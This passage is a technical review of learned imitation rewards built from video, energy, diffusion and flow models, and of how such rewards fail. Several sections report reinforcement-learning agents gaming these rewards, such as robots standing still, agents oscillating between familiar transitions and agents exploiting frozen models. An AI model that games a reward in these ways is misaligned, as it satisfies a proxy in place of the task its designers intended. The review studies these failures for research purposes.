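VIPER works in two stages. First, a network called a VQ-GAN compresses each frame of 64 × 64 pixels into a grid of codes from a fixed list of 1,024. The grid is 8 × 8 for visually plain tasks and 16 × 16 for others. An autoregressive transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, then learns to predict each code from the earlier codes in the same frame and in the frames before it. Both networks stay fixed while the agent learns. The reward is

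r = log p(x_{t+1} | x_{t−n}, …, x_t) + β r_expl

where x_{t+1} is the new frame, n is the number of earlier frames in view, and the log-likelihood is the sum of the log-probabilities of the new frame's codes. The second term is an exploration bonus with weight β. It stands in for the entropy in the reverse-KL objective, since the likeliest video need not look like a typical one. Depending on the learning algorithm, the bonus is either random network distillation or Plan2Explore, which pays for disagreement among ten models that predict the next step. Both kinds fade in situations the agent has met often.

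Codes are discrete, so the log-likelihood is never positive. If the model gives every code of an 8 × 8 frame a probability of 99%, the reward is −0.6. At 50% per code it is −44, and with a 16 × 16 grid the same 50% gives −177. The size of the grid therefore affects the reward much as the choice of units did for continuous states. Escontrela and colleagues also report that the VQ-GAN can leave out the ball in the Atari game Breakout if the grid is too small, and then no reward based on the codes can depend on where the ball is.

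### The 28 tasks

The tests covered 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite (simulated bodies that balance, swing or run), seven Atari games and six robot-arm tasks from RLBench. For the first two suites, the expert videos were the best 50 or 100 of 1,000 episodes per task from agents trained on the true rewards. For RLBench, a motion planner supplied 100 demonstrations per task. The VIPER agents saw only pixels and never received a task reward.

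VIPER beat Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), an adversarial imitation method, on average in the Control Suite and on Atari. The "Task Oracle", an agent trained on the true reward, did slightly better than VIPER in the Control Suite, where the oracle had dense rewards and full information about the state. On Atari, VIPER came close to the oracle.

On RLBench, VIPER beat the oracle. The task reward there is sparse and comes only after long sequences of actions, so the oracle had little to learn from, while VIPER's reward gave feedback at every frame. This result shows the value of frequent feedback, but not that VIPER surpassed its demonstrator, the motion planner.

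Escontrela and colleagues also compared the learned reward with the true one on 40 trajectories. Expert behaviour scored high on both, and random behaviour scored low on both. But the problem turned out to be a robot standing still, which resembles neither expert nor random behaviour.

### Robots that stood still

At RLBench's full frame rate, the model gave high likelihood to stationary trajectories, and the trained agents rarely moved or touched anything. Escontrela and colleagues suspect this happened because the high control frequency and the arm's slow acceleration at the start of each demonstration make consecutive frames nearly identical. Using only every fourth frame, both to train the model and to compute rewards, helped.

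An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose the expert's arm moves so slowly that the codes change only once every five frames, and the model predicts each frame from only the previous one. A perfect model then gives "no change" a probability of 0.8. A still robot receives a reward of log 0.8, or −0.22, per frame, while the expert averages −0.50. If the model uses only every fourth frame, the codes change between 80% of consecutive frames. The still robot's reward then falls to log 0.2, or −1.61, while the expert's average stays at −0.50.

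At the full frame rate, then, the robot can earn more reward by standing still even if the model is accurate. Each pair of identical frames is familiar from the demonstrations, and only the whole trajectory, in which the arm never starts moving, is unfamiliar. A longer context could also reveal this. In the example, a model given the last five changes or non-changes could predict when the next change was due. The RLBench models used four-frame clips, which span 12 control steps when subsampled and only 3 otherwise.

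This is a clear case in which a likelihood reward favoured undesired behaviour and agents learned it. Escontrela and colleagues describe it in a few sentences, without success rates or likelihoods for the full frame rate, so the size of the effect is unknown.

A later experiment supports the diagnosis. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, duplicated frames in expert videos, which leaves every image intact but interrupts the motion. VIPER's average reward rose by 7.0% on one collection of robot videos and by 5.3% on another, with 16 episodes in each. Shuffling the videos in chunks lowered it by 6.0% and 11.8%, so the model did react to frames in the wrong order. (The signs are more informative than the sizes, because a percentage change in a log-likelihood depends on where zero lies.)

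### The Pong scoreboard

The expert videos of Atari Pong show only games in which the opponent's score stays at zero. A learning agent soon loses points, and the screen then shows a score that is absent from the video model's training data. Escontrela and colleagues found that the agent tended to behave more erratically as soon as the opponent scored. When they masked the scoreboard while training the video model, the learned policies became more stable and performed better.

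They attribute the trouble to a noisier reward on unfamiliar scores. The model uses earlier frames to predict the next one, so an unfamiliar digit can presumably also upset its predictions for the ball and the paddles. If the digit had only lowered every later reward by the same amount, the ranking of moves would have stayed the same. The reward became less useful for the rest of the game, but the Pong agent, unlike the RLBench robots, did not seem to be seeking out a high reward.

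Masking works if someone already knows which part of the image causes the trouble. VIPER can help find that part because its reward is a sum over codes, each of which belongs to a patch of the image. Escontrela and colleagues displayed the codes' likelihoods as a brightness map, and for one random Atari trajectory the map was darkest around the ball. The same kind of map could show a designer that a scoreboard or a shadow dominates the reward.

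### Exploration, context and a new arm

In ablations on the Control Suite, the agents' behaviour collapsed without the exploration bonus, and performance improved as the bonus's weight was increased towards that of the likelihood. Results were more mixed on three tasks in XIPER, a 2026 follow-up described below. Setting β = 0 helped on some tasks but badly hurt performance on others, including a running task, so β = 1 was the safest choice.

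More frames of context also helped, with diminishing returns. With no context, the reward is just the likelihood of a single image. Escontrela and colleagues expect this to lead to stationary behaviour on many tasks, since the agent could hold the pose with the highest likelihood.

They also replaced the video model. MaskGIT, which predicts many codes in parallel, did much worse, possibly because its likelihoods are noisier, and made reward computation about eight times slower. A third model, based on a method called BYOL, predicts a summary of future frames and gives no likelihood. The reward falls as the prediction error rises. Agents trained on this reward often ended up in a stationary pose, which earned a high reward. Rewarding predictability therefore seems to risk stillness even when the model gives no likelihood.

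The last test required the model to assign high likelihood to something absent from its training data. The researchers trained one model on 23 tasks with a Sawyer arm and 30 with a Franka arm, with 20 tasks common to both. They then tested it on a saucepan task for which the training data included no Franka demonstrations. The model produced plausible videos of the Franka arm doing the task and assigned higher likelihood to expert trajectories than to random ones. A reinforcement-learning agent learned the task with this likelihood as its reward.

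A model that gave high probability only to close copies of its training videos would have failed here. Generalization is useful when it gives high likelihood to the right behaviour in a new scene, but it can also do harm by giving high likelihood to the wrong behaviour. The saucepan result covers only one combination of arm and task, though, and the arm and the task were each familiar on their own.

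### Rewarding predictability instead

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Reward*, criticized VIPER for the opposite error. Its reward dropped sharply on expert videos outside the training set that showed equally good behaviour. They blamed both the video model, which struggled with complex motion, and the use of likelihood.

Their reward depends on how varied the model's predictions are. Given the last two frames, a video diffusion model generates a possible next frame from random noise. The reward is an estimate of

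E[log p(z | previous frames)]

where z is a frame that the model itself generates. This is the negative conditional entropy, which is high when the predictions are all alike and low when they vary. The frame that actually follows doesn't enter until the next step, when it becomes part of the context.

If the model assigns 90% probability to one continuation and 10% to another, and the agent produces the second, VIPER's reward is log 0.1, or −2.3. The entropy-based reward is −0.33 whichever continuation occurs. It therefore penalizes an expert less for taking a rare but legitimate route, as long as the model's predictions remain narrow afterwards.

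The method relies on predictions becoming more varied in unfamiliar situations. Huang and colleagues checked this on seven simulated tasks by comparing several predictions from the same context. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, predictions averaged 0.94 for expert trajectories and 0.83 for random ones. A second measure showed slightly more variety when 75% of the actions were random than when all were. Training does not ensure that predictions vary in every unfamiliar situation, so a narrow prediction there could make the reward falsely high, as a falsely high density would. Escontrela and colleagues had listed a preference for predictable states as a limitation of VIPER when the training videos contain randomness, and the new reward makes that preference explicit.

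Huang and colleagues then standardized the reward by subtracting its mean on expert videos and dividing by its standard deviation there. The full reward is

(1 − α) r_entropy + α r_novelty + r_task

with random network distillation as the novelty term and α = 0.95 for every task but one. The standardized entropy thus has a weight of only 0.05. The exception was Pen, in which a robot hand turns a pen, where they set α to zero because too much exploration made the hand drop it. In the ablation, performance fell when α was much smaller than 0.95, and Huang and colleagues suggest that an agent dominated by the learned reward can get stuck in a local optimum.

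On seven gripper tasks from the MetaWorld suite and three hand tasks from Adroit, they report improvements of 38% and 35% over the best competing methods, with five runs each. All methods also received the task reward. VIPER did worse than novelty alone, which they attribute to its log-likelihoods being large enough to overwhelm the exploration bonus. Standardizing VIPER's reward in the same way improved its results, but it remained behind. Part of its poor performance therefore came from the lack of standardization rather than from the video model.

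They also tried both rewards with both video models on the two hardest hand tasks. Entropy worked better than likelihood, and the diffusion model worked better than the transformer, although these results come from three seeds. Some of the gain may come from randomness, since each reward uses one generated frame and performance fell when they removed the sampling noise. The reward also transferred to five MetaWorld tasks that were not in its training videos, and it beat VIPER on most of them.

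### A retest in 2026

Li and colleagues tested both rewards again on 12 tasks from MetaWorld and four from another simulator, ManiSkill. Every agent received the sparse task reward and the same kind of novelty bonus. They compared their own method, DiTaR, with competitors including ReWiND, which learns to predict how far a task has progressed.

| Learned reward | MetaWorld success | ManiSkill success |
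|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 74.6% |
| VIPER | 39.9% | 40.9% |
| Diffusion Reward | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| ReWiND | 65.2% | 55.0% |
| DiTaR | 94.3% | 87.5% |

In the retest, adding VIPER or Diffusion Reward gave worse results than adding no learned reward. This is hard to reconcile with the gains that Huang and colleagues reported, since the retest used their learning pipeline and a similar weighting. However, some of the tasks were different, all learned rewards shared the same weights on each task, and in both papers the best-performing method was the researchers' own. The retest shows that the two older rewards' success on one set of tasks doesn't guarantee success on another, but it doesn't prove that they are harmful in general.

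DiTaR first tries to separate what matters for the task from lighting, background and camera position. A flow-based model then predicts the task-relevant part of a short clip from the preceding frames and a written instruction. If e is the prediction error, the score is φ = exp(−e), which lies between 0 and 1, and the reward is the change in the score over four steps:

r = φ_t − φ_{t−4}

The score is bounded, so no clip can earn an arbitrarily high reward. As with a shaping potential, rewarding changes in the score removes most of the incentive to stand still. A small constant remains because Li and colleagues subtract the average reward on the training videos. The policy-invariance theorem doesn't cover this reward exactly, because φ depends on past frames and the formula leaves out the discount factor.

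Two ablations tested these choices. Using the score φ itself as the reward at every step slowed learning on several tasks and made little difference on one. Replacing the task-relevant representation with an ordinary one cut MetaWorld success from 94.3% to 67.2%. Turning the camera by 8° still changed DiTaR's reward by 28% on MetaWorld expert videos, and VIPER's by 41%, even though the robot's behavior was the same.

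The comparison on a real robot arm used 150 fixed demonstrations, relabelled with each reward. Policies trained on VIPER's labels succeeded in 5 of 30 trials, and those trained on DiTaR's in 25. The agents could not act during training, so they could not look for unfamiliar frames with a high reward.

### Still clips and goal videos

Another way to deal with stillness is to compare a video with a frozen version of itself. *SPAR* (2026) does this for video generators instead of robots. It repeats the first and middle frames to make two static clips, measures how well a fixed model predicts them, and rewards the generator with

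(error on the static clips) − (error on the video)

This removes the effect of differences in appearance that make some scenes harder to predict than others. It doesn't by itself reward motion, because a completely frozen video scores zero and a moving one scores higher only if the model predicts it better than its static clips.

Whether stillness is easy to predict depends on the model. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) examined ten videos with V-JEPA 2, a model that predicts features of a video instead of its pixels. The segment with the highest error in each video contained a lot of motion, but six of the videos also had a nearly static segment with a high error. A comparison with frozen versions identified all six of these segments, because freezing the frames did not lower the error.

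*Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a pretrained video generator to produce a video of the goal, then rewards the agent for similarity to that video rather than for likelihood. A motionless robot therefore earns reward only if its pose already resembles the goal. However, the reward depends on the generated video showing the goal correctly.

### Checking unfamiliar frames

*Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (Yang, Zu and colleagues, 2026) introduces XIPER, which uses a translation network to redraw the agent's unfamiliar frames in the style of the expert's videos before VIPER's likelihood scores them as a reward. The agent differed from the expert in colour on eight test tasks and had a thicker body on three. VIPER without this translation performed reasonably well with the new colour, but its performance collapsed with the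 new body shape. XIPER outperformed the other methods tested on most tasks.

The translation adds another risk, because if it redraws a bad pose as a good one, the agent earns a high reward for the bad pose. On a pole-balancing task, a modest loss of translation quality caused complete failure. The learned reward tracked the true one on 100 expert and random trajectories of a running task, but as with VIPER's own check, none came from an agent that was seeking out errors.

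The most explicit safeguards are in STDR, which Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*. A vision-language model divides expert videos into K stages, such as approaching, grasping and placing. Other networks learn to recognize the current stage j, counted from 0, and the progress q within it, from 0 to 1. Until the task succeeds, the reward is

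(j + q) / K

and success earns 1. Three checks can lower it. An autoencoder, trained to reconstruct familiar frames, sets the stage back to 0 if its error is too large. A second detector measures how far the frame's features lie from the expert's, allowing for their usual spread and correlations. As the distance grows, the progress estimate relies more on the nearest expert example, and beyond a threshold it becomes zero. On some tasks, a third check also requires a stable grasp before the stage can advance.

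Without the grasp check, agents often moved towards the target with an empty gripper or dropped the object on the way, because the reward advanced to the next stage too soon.

With the checks in place, STDR beat two rewards based on similarity to a goal image on all 14 tasks. It roughly matched hand-written rewards on two ManiSkill tasks but reached only 63% success on picking up a cube, compared with 96% for the hand-written reward. The ablations removed the stages, the progress estimate and the grasp check, but not the two detectors of unfamiliar frames, so the results don't show how much those detectors contributed. Both detectors flag inputs that are too far from the expert's, so they would miss a robot that stops in a familiar pose and keeps receiving the reward for that stage. If success ended the episode, waiting near the end of the last stage could yield more total reward than finishing.

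## Energy and diffusion models as imitation rewards

Unlike normalizing flows, energy-based and diffusion models don't use invertible steps. They learn only how the log-density changes from point to point, which is enough to rank states. They also train on demonstrations with added noise, so the training data covers some of the space around the demonstrations.

### Energy, score and denoising

An *energy function* E gives every input x a number and defines a density by

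p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

where Z is the integral of exp(−E(x)) over all inputs. Taking logarithms gives log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z, so −E is the log-density up to a constant, and low energy means high density. (Some papers flip the sign.) Z is too hard to compute for a large network. A reward of −E therefore contains an unknown outer offset, which matters if the agent can end the episode.

The *score* is the gradient of the log-density with respect to the input:

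∇ log p(x) = −∇E(x)

Z is the same for every x, so it drops out of the score. For a one-dimensional normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the score is −(x − μ)/s², which points towards the mean and grows in magnitude with distance from it.

Nobody knows the true score of a set of demonstrations, but *denoising score matching* lets a network learn one from examples:

1. Pick a demonstrated input x and a noise level σ.
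2. Draw ε from a standard bell curve and form x′ = x + σε.
3. Compare the network's score at x′ with −ε/σ, an arrow from x′ back towards x.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the squared difference, and repeat.

Several demonstrations can lead to the same x′, so the network can't match every target and does best by predicting their average, which is exactly the score of the noisy data. Suppose half the demonstrations are at 0, half are at 1, and σ = 0.5. A noisy point at 1 came from a demonstration at 1 with probability 0.88 and from one at 0 with probability 0.12. The target is 0 in the first case and −4 in the second, so the average weighted by these probabilities is −0.48.

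With a small σ, every x′ lies close to a demonstration, so the network gets no training targets farther away. A large σ supplies distant targets but blurs the demonstrations. Researchers therefore train on many noise levels at once.

Noise covers the space around the demonstrations only thinly. In 210 dimensions, it moves a point by about 14.5σ in total but only by about σ along any direction chosen in advance. A robot that falls over leaves the demonstrations in a specific direction, and random noise almost never produces that pose, so the network's output for that pose is still extrapolation.

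### NEAR and its ladder of noise levels

*Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) trains an energy function on motion-capture recordings and uses it to reward a simulated humanoid. The recordings contain no actions, so the inputs are transitions (s, s′), with 105 numbers per state. High energy means high density here. The method uses 50 noise levels, from σ = 20 down to σ = 0.01, each about 14% below the previous one. The energy network stays fixed while the agent learns.

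The agent starts at σ = 20. At each new level, the algorithm records the average energy of the agent's transitions over the first few policy updates and later computes

progress = (current average) / (average on entering the level) − 1

If progress exceeds a threshold α, training moves to the next smaller σ. If it falls below −α, training moves back to a larger one, so that an agent whose behaviour has got worse still receives guidance. (In IL-flOw, the agent chose the noise level itself.)

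This rule depends on the energy's unknown constant. A rise from 10 to 11 counts as 10% progress. Adding 90 to every energy changes neither the score nor the training loss, but the same improvement, now from 100 to 101, counts as 1%. If the averages are negative, the formula as published treats an improvement as a decline.

### Noise level and scale

In principle, raising the noise level σ can change where the reward is highest, which changing the scale k cannot. Suppose half the demonstrators pass an obstacle at −1 and half at +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. At 0, where the obstacle stands, the log-density is 49 below the two peaks. Lowering k to 0.01 shrinks this gap to 0.49, but the reward is still highest on the two demonstrated routes. Noise with σ = 1 merges the two peaks into one at 0, where the log-density is about 0.07 higher than on the routes.

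The scale k determines how much a difference in log-density changes the reward, and the noise level σ determines how far apart two states must be for the reward to distinguish them. For a single one-dimensional bell curve, k and σ have the same effect on reward differences. When σ is large, the reward can be highest at a state that no demonstrator visited, even if the model fits the noisy demonstrations perfectly. A high-noise reward is therefore useful for bringing a distant agent close to the demonstrated states, but a lower noise level is needed after that.

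NEAR simplifies this in a way that partly undoes it. The network computes a single energy e(x), and the reward at level σ is e(x)/σ. Moving down one level therefore only multiplies every energy by about 1.17, which leaves the ranking of transitions unchanged. Changing levels rescales the reward, as k would, but doesn't change the distance over which the reward is blurred.

Training on all the levels still improves the shared energy. To match the target −ε/σ, the gradient of e has to be −ε, whose length is about the same at every level. At the noisy training points, e therefore falls at a similar rate near the data and far from it, instead of flattening out.

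The size of the energy reward r matters in NEAR because the final reward is tanh((r − r′)/10), where r′ is the highest of the agent's last three average rewards. At σ = 20, two transitions whose values of e differ by 20 differ by at most 0.1 in final reward. At σ = 0.01, the same difference can move the final reward from nearly −1 to nearly +1. The tanh also keeps the final reward below 1, so an overrated transition can't get an enormous reward.

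### NEAR against an adversarial reward

Diwan and colleagues compared NEAR with AMP, the adversarial method from the VIPER tests, in five runs per motion. They measured pose error, which is the average distance in metres between the agent's body parts and the expert's, and smoothness, which should be close to the expert's.

| Motion (recordings) | Pose error: NEAR | AMP | Smoothness: NEAR | AMP | Expert |
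|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking (74) | 0.51 | 0.51 | −7.5 | −8.8 | −5.4 |
| Running (26) | 0.62 | 0.65 | −7.2 | −9.7 | −3.8 |
| Left punch (19) | 0.37 | 0.32 | −6.9 | −9.9 | −1.7 |
| Crane pose (3) | 0.94 | 0.82 | −6.6 | −8.1 | −12.3 |
| Mummy walk (1) | 0.66 | 0.41 | −4.7 | −13.8 | −4.7 |
| Spin kick (1) | 0.78 | 0.58 | −5.6 | −3.2 | −3.4 |

NEAR and AMP perform about equally well on walking and running. With only a single recording to learn from, NEAR has clearly higher pose error, which Diwan and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of learning a distribution from so little data. On the mummy walk, NEAR's smoothness almost exactly matches the expert's, but its pose error is 60% higher than AMP's, so smooth motion is weak evidence of good imitation. When the researchers added a task reward for reaching a target, NEAR earned more of it than AMP while walking (2.75 against 2.23) and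 running (1.74 against −0.15), but slightly less when the agent also had to punch the target.

Switching levels helped only on the crane pose, where the error was 0.94 with switching and 1.38 at a fixed σ of about 9.2. It made no real difference on walking and running. At the smaller values of σ, the return often dropped right after a switch. Diwan and colleagues attribute this to the new energy being poorly defined for some of the agent's transitions. Since all levels share one energy, the change in reward size could also be responsible.

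They report another failure that doesn't require any error in the model. If the recordings contain a transition and its reverse equally often, agents, including those trained with AMP, tend to settle into a poor local optimum. For example, an agent could move back and forth between two states and earn the reward for a demonstrated transition at every step. The whole sequence would be wrong even though each step was familiar, as with the robots that stood still under VIPER.

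The experiments provide little evidence about states far from the recordings, because every episode started from a recorded pose and ended when the humanoid fell. The accompanying proof shows that noisy data have a smooth density and that a large enough network can approximate the score. It doesn't show that a trained network does so, or that unfamiliar transitions get a low reward.

### DIFO and the frozen diffusion model

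A diffusion model learns by the same denoising procedure, usually with the noise ε as the target. *Diffusion Imitation from Observation* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024; a different group from the one behind Diffusion Reward) trains such a model to predict the noise from the current state s and a noisy copy of the next state s′. The average squared error L approximates a bound on the likelihood of s′ given s, so −L can serve as a reward much like log p(s′|s).

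They warn that an agent can exploit such a frozen model by finding low-error states that are "drastically different from expert states". Standing still is one plausible way to do this, as with IL-flOw's transition density, because a motionless robot's next state is easy to predict.

In a test on eight tasks with five seeds each, agents trained on the frozen model learned poorly on most tasks, with closing a drawer the exception. Huang and colleagues attribute this to exploitation, which fits the result. But as with Wu's runs that never converged, the learning curves could also result from a reward that gave too little guidance.

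Their method, DIFO, adds a label to the model's input, which marks a transition as the expert's or the agent's. This gives two errors for every transition, L_E and L_A, and a discriminator

D = sigmoid(λ(L_A − L_E))

where λ controls how sharply D responds. Training pushes D towards 1 on expert transitions and towards 0 on the agent's, and the agent earns more for a higher D. (The printed reward, log(1 − D), has the opposite sign to the one the text describes.) Episodes have a fixed length on every task except car racing, which avoids the bias from ending early or late.

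DIFO matched or beat the best competing method on all eight tasks. On a maze for a four-legged robot, DIFO's success rate fell only from 80% to 70% when the number of demonstrations dropped from 200 to 50, while the strongest competitor's fell to 20%. With 25 demonstrations, DIFO succeeded about 20% of the time and the others almost never did.

In an ablation on two tasks, agents failed to learn without the training to distinguish expert transitions from the agent's, but performed only slightly worse without the ordinary denoising loss on expert data. Using the agent's own transitions seems to have contributed more than having a good density model of the expert.

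### SMILING and FM-IRL

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusing States and Matching Scores*, unrelated to the peg experiment, keep the expert's model and the agent's model separate. Their method, SMILING, first trains a diffusion model on the expert's states. In each round it trains another on the states from all the agent's earlier policies, and the agent then learns to minimize the cost

c(s) = L_E(s) − L_A(s)

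Part of the expert model's denoising error is unavoidable because the noise is random. If the agent's model fits well, it has only this unavoidable error on the agent's states. Subtracting its error from the expert model's leaves the squared difference between the two models' scores, so the average cost is zero if the scores match and positive otherwise. If the agent's model is exact, the agent can't push its average cost below zero by staying in states that the expert's model denoises well.

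In *FM-IRL*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) use *flow matching*, which trains a network to predict the velocity that carries noise towards data. Their model covers states and actions together and takes an expert-or-agent label, as DIFO's does. With their discriminator, the reward log D − log(1 − D) simplifies to the agent-label error minus the expert-label error. All three methods therefore compute nearly the same quantity:

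| Method | What the model describes | Expert errors during learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIFO | Next state, given the current one | Keep changing | Rises with L_A − L_E |
| SMILING | A single state | Fixed for each state | L_A − L_E, normalized |
| FM-IRL | State and action together | Keep changing | L_A − L_E |

The property in the third column determines how far the agent's data can correct a falsely high reward. Suppose a transition that no expert made has L_E = 0.1 and L_A = 0.3 at first, so its reward, L_A − L_E, is 0.2. As the agent repeats it, training in DIFO or FM-IRL lowers L_A, perhaps to 0.1, and raises L_E, perhaps to 0.4, so the reward falls to −0.3. If the corresponding state had the same initial errors in SMILING, L_E would stay at 0.1, and because L_A can't fall below zero, the reward couldn't fall below −0.1. The agent would still lose its reason to stay there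 all the time, but the expert's model would still wrongly give the state a low error. Earlier methods based on density ratios differed in the same way, depending on whether they trained the two models separately or together.

Wu and colleagues nevertheless prove a guarantee for SMILING. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the learned policies' expected total cost on the true task exceeds the expert's by at most

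√(Vε) + εH

Here H is the number of steps, and V is the variance of the total cost under either the expert or the learned policies, whichever variance is smaller. The term ε is the sum of the errors in the expert's score, in fitting the agent's scores and in reinforcement learning. The error in the expert's score is measured only on states the expert visits, so the theorem doesn't require that score to be correct anywhere else. Roughly, a model that is accurate on the expert's states has little probability left for other regions, and the agent's term limits the time the agent spends there, as the entropy term did.

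The proof also assumes that reinforcement learning finds a nearly optimal policy in every round and that the network can represent the score of any policy the agent might have. With few demonstrations, the estimate of the expert's score may be inaccurate even on the expert's own states. If V is close to zero, the bound is inversely proportional to the number of expert samples, so four times the data cuts it to a quarter instead of half.

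In experiments with five expert episodes per task, containing states but no actions, SMILING beat all competitors on five of six tasks. On a task in which a humanoid has to sit, it learned fastest, but no method reached the expert's level. The reward in these experiments differs from the theoretical one because Wu and colleagues rescaled the costs in each batch to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. A state's reward therefore depends on the other states in its batch, and even if every state in a batch is bad, some still earn a positive reward. Rescaling also shifts the rewards by a different amount in each batch, but the agent could not benefit from this by ending episodes early, since they always lasted 1,000 steps.

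### What the correction costs

As with coupled flows, the correction comes only after the agent has visited an overrated state, which is tolerable in simulation but may be expensive on a real robot. The correction can also fade after the agent leaves the state, because newer experience replaces the old in the training data, and the agent may then return. SMILING guards against this by keeping the states from all earlier policies. This makes correction slower, because after 100 rounds of equal size, a state first found in the latest round makes up at most 1% of the data.

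The reward also changes during training, so a policy that scored well earlier can suddenly score badly. Diwan and colleagues show an AMP agent whose stylised walk deteriorated after 16 million training samples. In the SMILING experiments, a discriminator-based method learned a running task faster at first, but its performance oscillated heavily after two million steps. Another baseline, which combines a diffusion model with a discriminator, collapsed on all four humanoid tasks when its network weights diverged.

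Training is still adversarial when the discriminator's architecture is replaced. Wu and colleagues present score matching as simple regression, which is true of each fitting step, but they describe the whole procedure as a two-player game. DIFO's training became unstable when Huang and colleagues applied the ordinary denoising loss to the agent's data as well.

Wan and colleagues warn that an expressive model easily overfits the expert's data and then gives misleading rewards on unseen states. They add a penalty to the agent's objective:

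β · ‖a_π − a_G‖²

The expert-labelled model generates a state and an action a_G, and the penalty measures how far the agent's action a_π is from a_G. This keeps the agent close to expert behaviour, which makes unfamiliar states rarer. But if the generated states resemble the expert's, the penalty gives no guidance on what to do once the agent has left them. The paper reports better generalization than flow-matching policies that only copy the expert, and more robustness to mediocre demonstrations.

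### EnergyFlow and the expert's preferences

In *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) return to a model trained on demonstrations alone. Their EnergyFlow network outputs a single energy E(a, s) for an action in a given state, and low energy means high density. The energy's negative gradient with respect to the action is the denoising field, which turns random noise into an action. The same network therefore provides both a policy and a candidate reward.

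An ordinary diffusion policy outputs the arrows directly, and they may not be the gradient of any function. Following them around a loop could then imply that action 1 is better than 2, 2 better than 3, and 3 better than 1. A scalar energy can't produce such a cycle because it gives each action a single value.

The link to reward rests on an assumption about the expert, namely that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)/α). Q* is the best achievable return after the action, including a bonus for varied behaviour, and α controls how random the expert is. Differentiating the logarithm gives

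∇ₐ Q*(s, a) = α ∇ₐ log π_E(a|s)

so a perfectly learned energy equals −Q*/α plus an unknown term c(s). This is a proof, and a short one. It also shows what demonstrations can't provide: they reveal which action the expert prefers in a state, but not how good the state is.

The unknown c(s) makes the raw energy a poor reward, because an agent could collect it by staying in states where c(s) is favourable. Ji and colleagues therefore subtract the average energy of 16 random actions in the same state:

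reward = −(E(a, s) − average of E(a′, s))

This removes c(s) but adds another state-dependent term. Suppose that close to the peg's hole, random actions have an average energy of 50 and a slightly wrong action has an energy of 10, while inside the hole every action has about the same energy. The agent then earns 40 per step for hovering beside the hole and roughly zero for sitting in it.

Subtracting the exact normalizing constant would work better in theory. Under the same assumption,

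α log π_E(a|s) = r(s, a) + γE[V*(s′)] − V*(s)

where V* is the value of a state under Q*. The right-hand side is the true reward plus a potential-based shaping term with V* as the potential, so it preserves the optimal policy. But computing that constant requires an integral over all actions in every state.

### The bounds for unfamiliar inputs

Ji and colleagues also prove that if the score is off by at most η, the energy difference between two actions a and a′ is off by at most η‖a − a′‖. They assume the bound η holds everywhere, including in unfamiliar states, where it is in doubt. They justify this by the smoothness of neural networks, but a smooth function can still be far from the right one.

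Their bound for unfamiliar data has three parts:

error on new data ≤ training error + ½ · (distance between the two data sources) + complexity / √n

where n is the number of training examples. The complexity term grows with the square root of the number of action coordinates for an unrestricted field, but depends on the smoothness of the learned features for a gradient field. That favours EnergyFlow only if the smoothness constant doesn't itself grow with the number of coordinates. A smaller upper bound also doesn't prove a smaller error. The distance term remains however much data there is, and the bound, like an AUROC, covers only an average over new inputs that the agent didn't choose.

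As a policy, EnergyFlow averaged 93.8% success on five tasks from the RoboMimic suite, compared with 91.2% for an ordinary diffusion policy and 66.5% for an agent trained with NEAR. It also held up better than the diffusion and flow policies when the researchers moved objects from their usual starting positions. These results don't show whether EnergyFlow's energy is a safe reward, because they only measure how well the policy performs.

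To test the reward, Ji and colleagues trained Soft Actor-Critic agents for 200,000 steps on two RoboMimic tasks. Agents rewarded with the raw energy stopped improving early, which the researchers attribute to agents staying in common states. Agents given the centred reward did nearly as well as those given a hand-designed dense reward, and combining the centred reward with the sparse task reward worked best. The researchers say centring helps because it rewards transitions instead of state density, but the formula contains no next state.

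The energy network also takes a time t as input, which sets the noise level σ. On one of the two tasks, fitting a nut onto a peg, success varied with the t used to compute the reward:

| t | σ | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0100 | 94.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.0101 | 95.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.0107 | 88.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 78.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 72.6% |

Ji and colleagues call the method robust over the first three settings, but σ changes by only 7% across that range in their noise schedule, so the result is weak evidence about the method's sensitivity to noise.

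The EnergyFlow abstract states that the energy reward outperforms adversarial and likelihood-based rewards. The reinforcement-learning test includes no adversarial reward, and its only likelihood-based reward is EnergyFlow's own raw energy. An energy reward trained against the agent's data appears only in the imitation results, where EnergyFlow's policy had the advantage of copying the expert's actions directly.

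## Density models as exploration bonuses

The rewards described so far are higher when an agent's behavior resembles someone else's recorded behavior. Exploration bonuses usually do the opposite, rewarding the agent for reaching states that are unlikely under a model of its own past. If that model assigns too high a density to a new state, the agent receives little reward for finding it.

In the earlier three-state example with k = 0.5 and b = e⁻¹⁰, the imitation bonus was −1 in the familiar state, −5 in the far state and +0.5 in the overrated one. Reversing the sign gives +1, +5 and −0.5. An exploring agent would head for the far state and neglect the overrated one, which has a lower bonus than even the familiar state.

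This failure is harder to notice than the one in imitation, where the agent goes to the overrated state and its designer can see it misbehave. An exploring agent avoids that state, so unless it gets there by chance, the model receives no data that could correct the error. Image models assign higher likelihood to plain pictures than to random noise, so a bonus of −log p could give a game-playing agent almost no reward for entering a dark, empty room it had never seen, and a large reward for watching static.

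### From densities to counts

In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) based their bonus on how much a state's probability changes when the density model trains on that state once more.

Bellemare and colleagues started from visit counts. In an environment with few states, an agent can count its visits N to each state. Its uncertainty about a state shrinks roughly as 1/√N, and a bonus proportional to 1/√N provably limits how far the agent falls short of the best policy. In a video game, however, almost every frame is new, so nearly all the counts are zero. The researchers therefore wanted a count that treats similar frames as partly the same.

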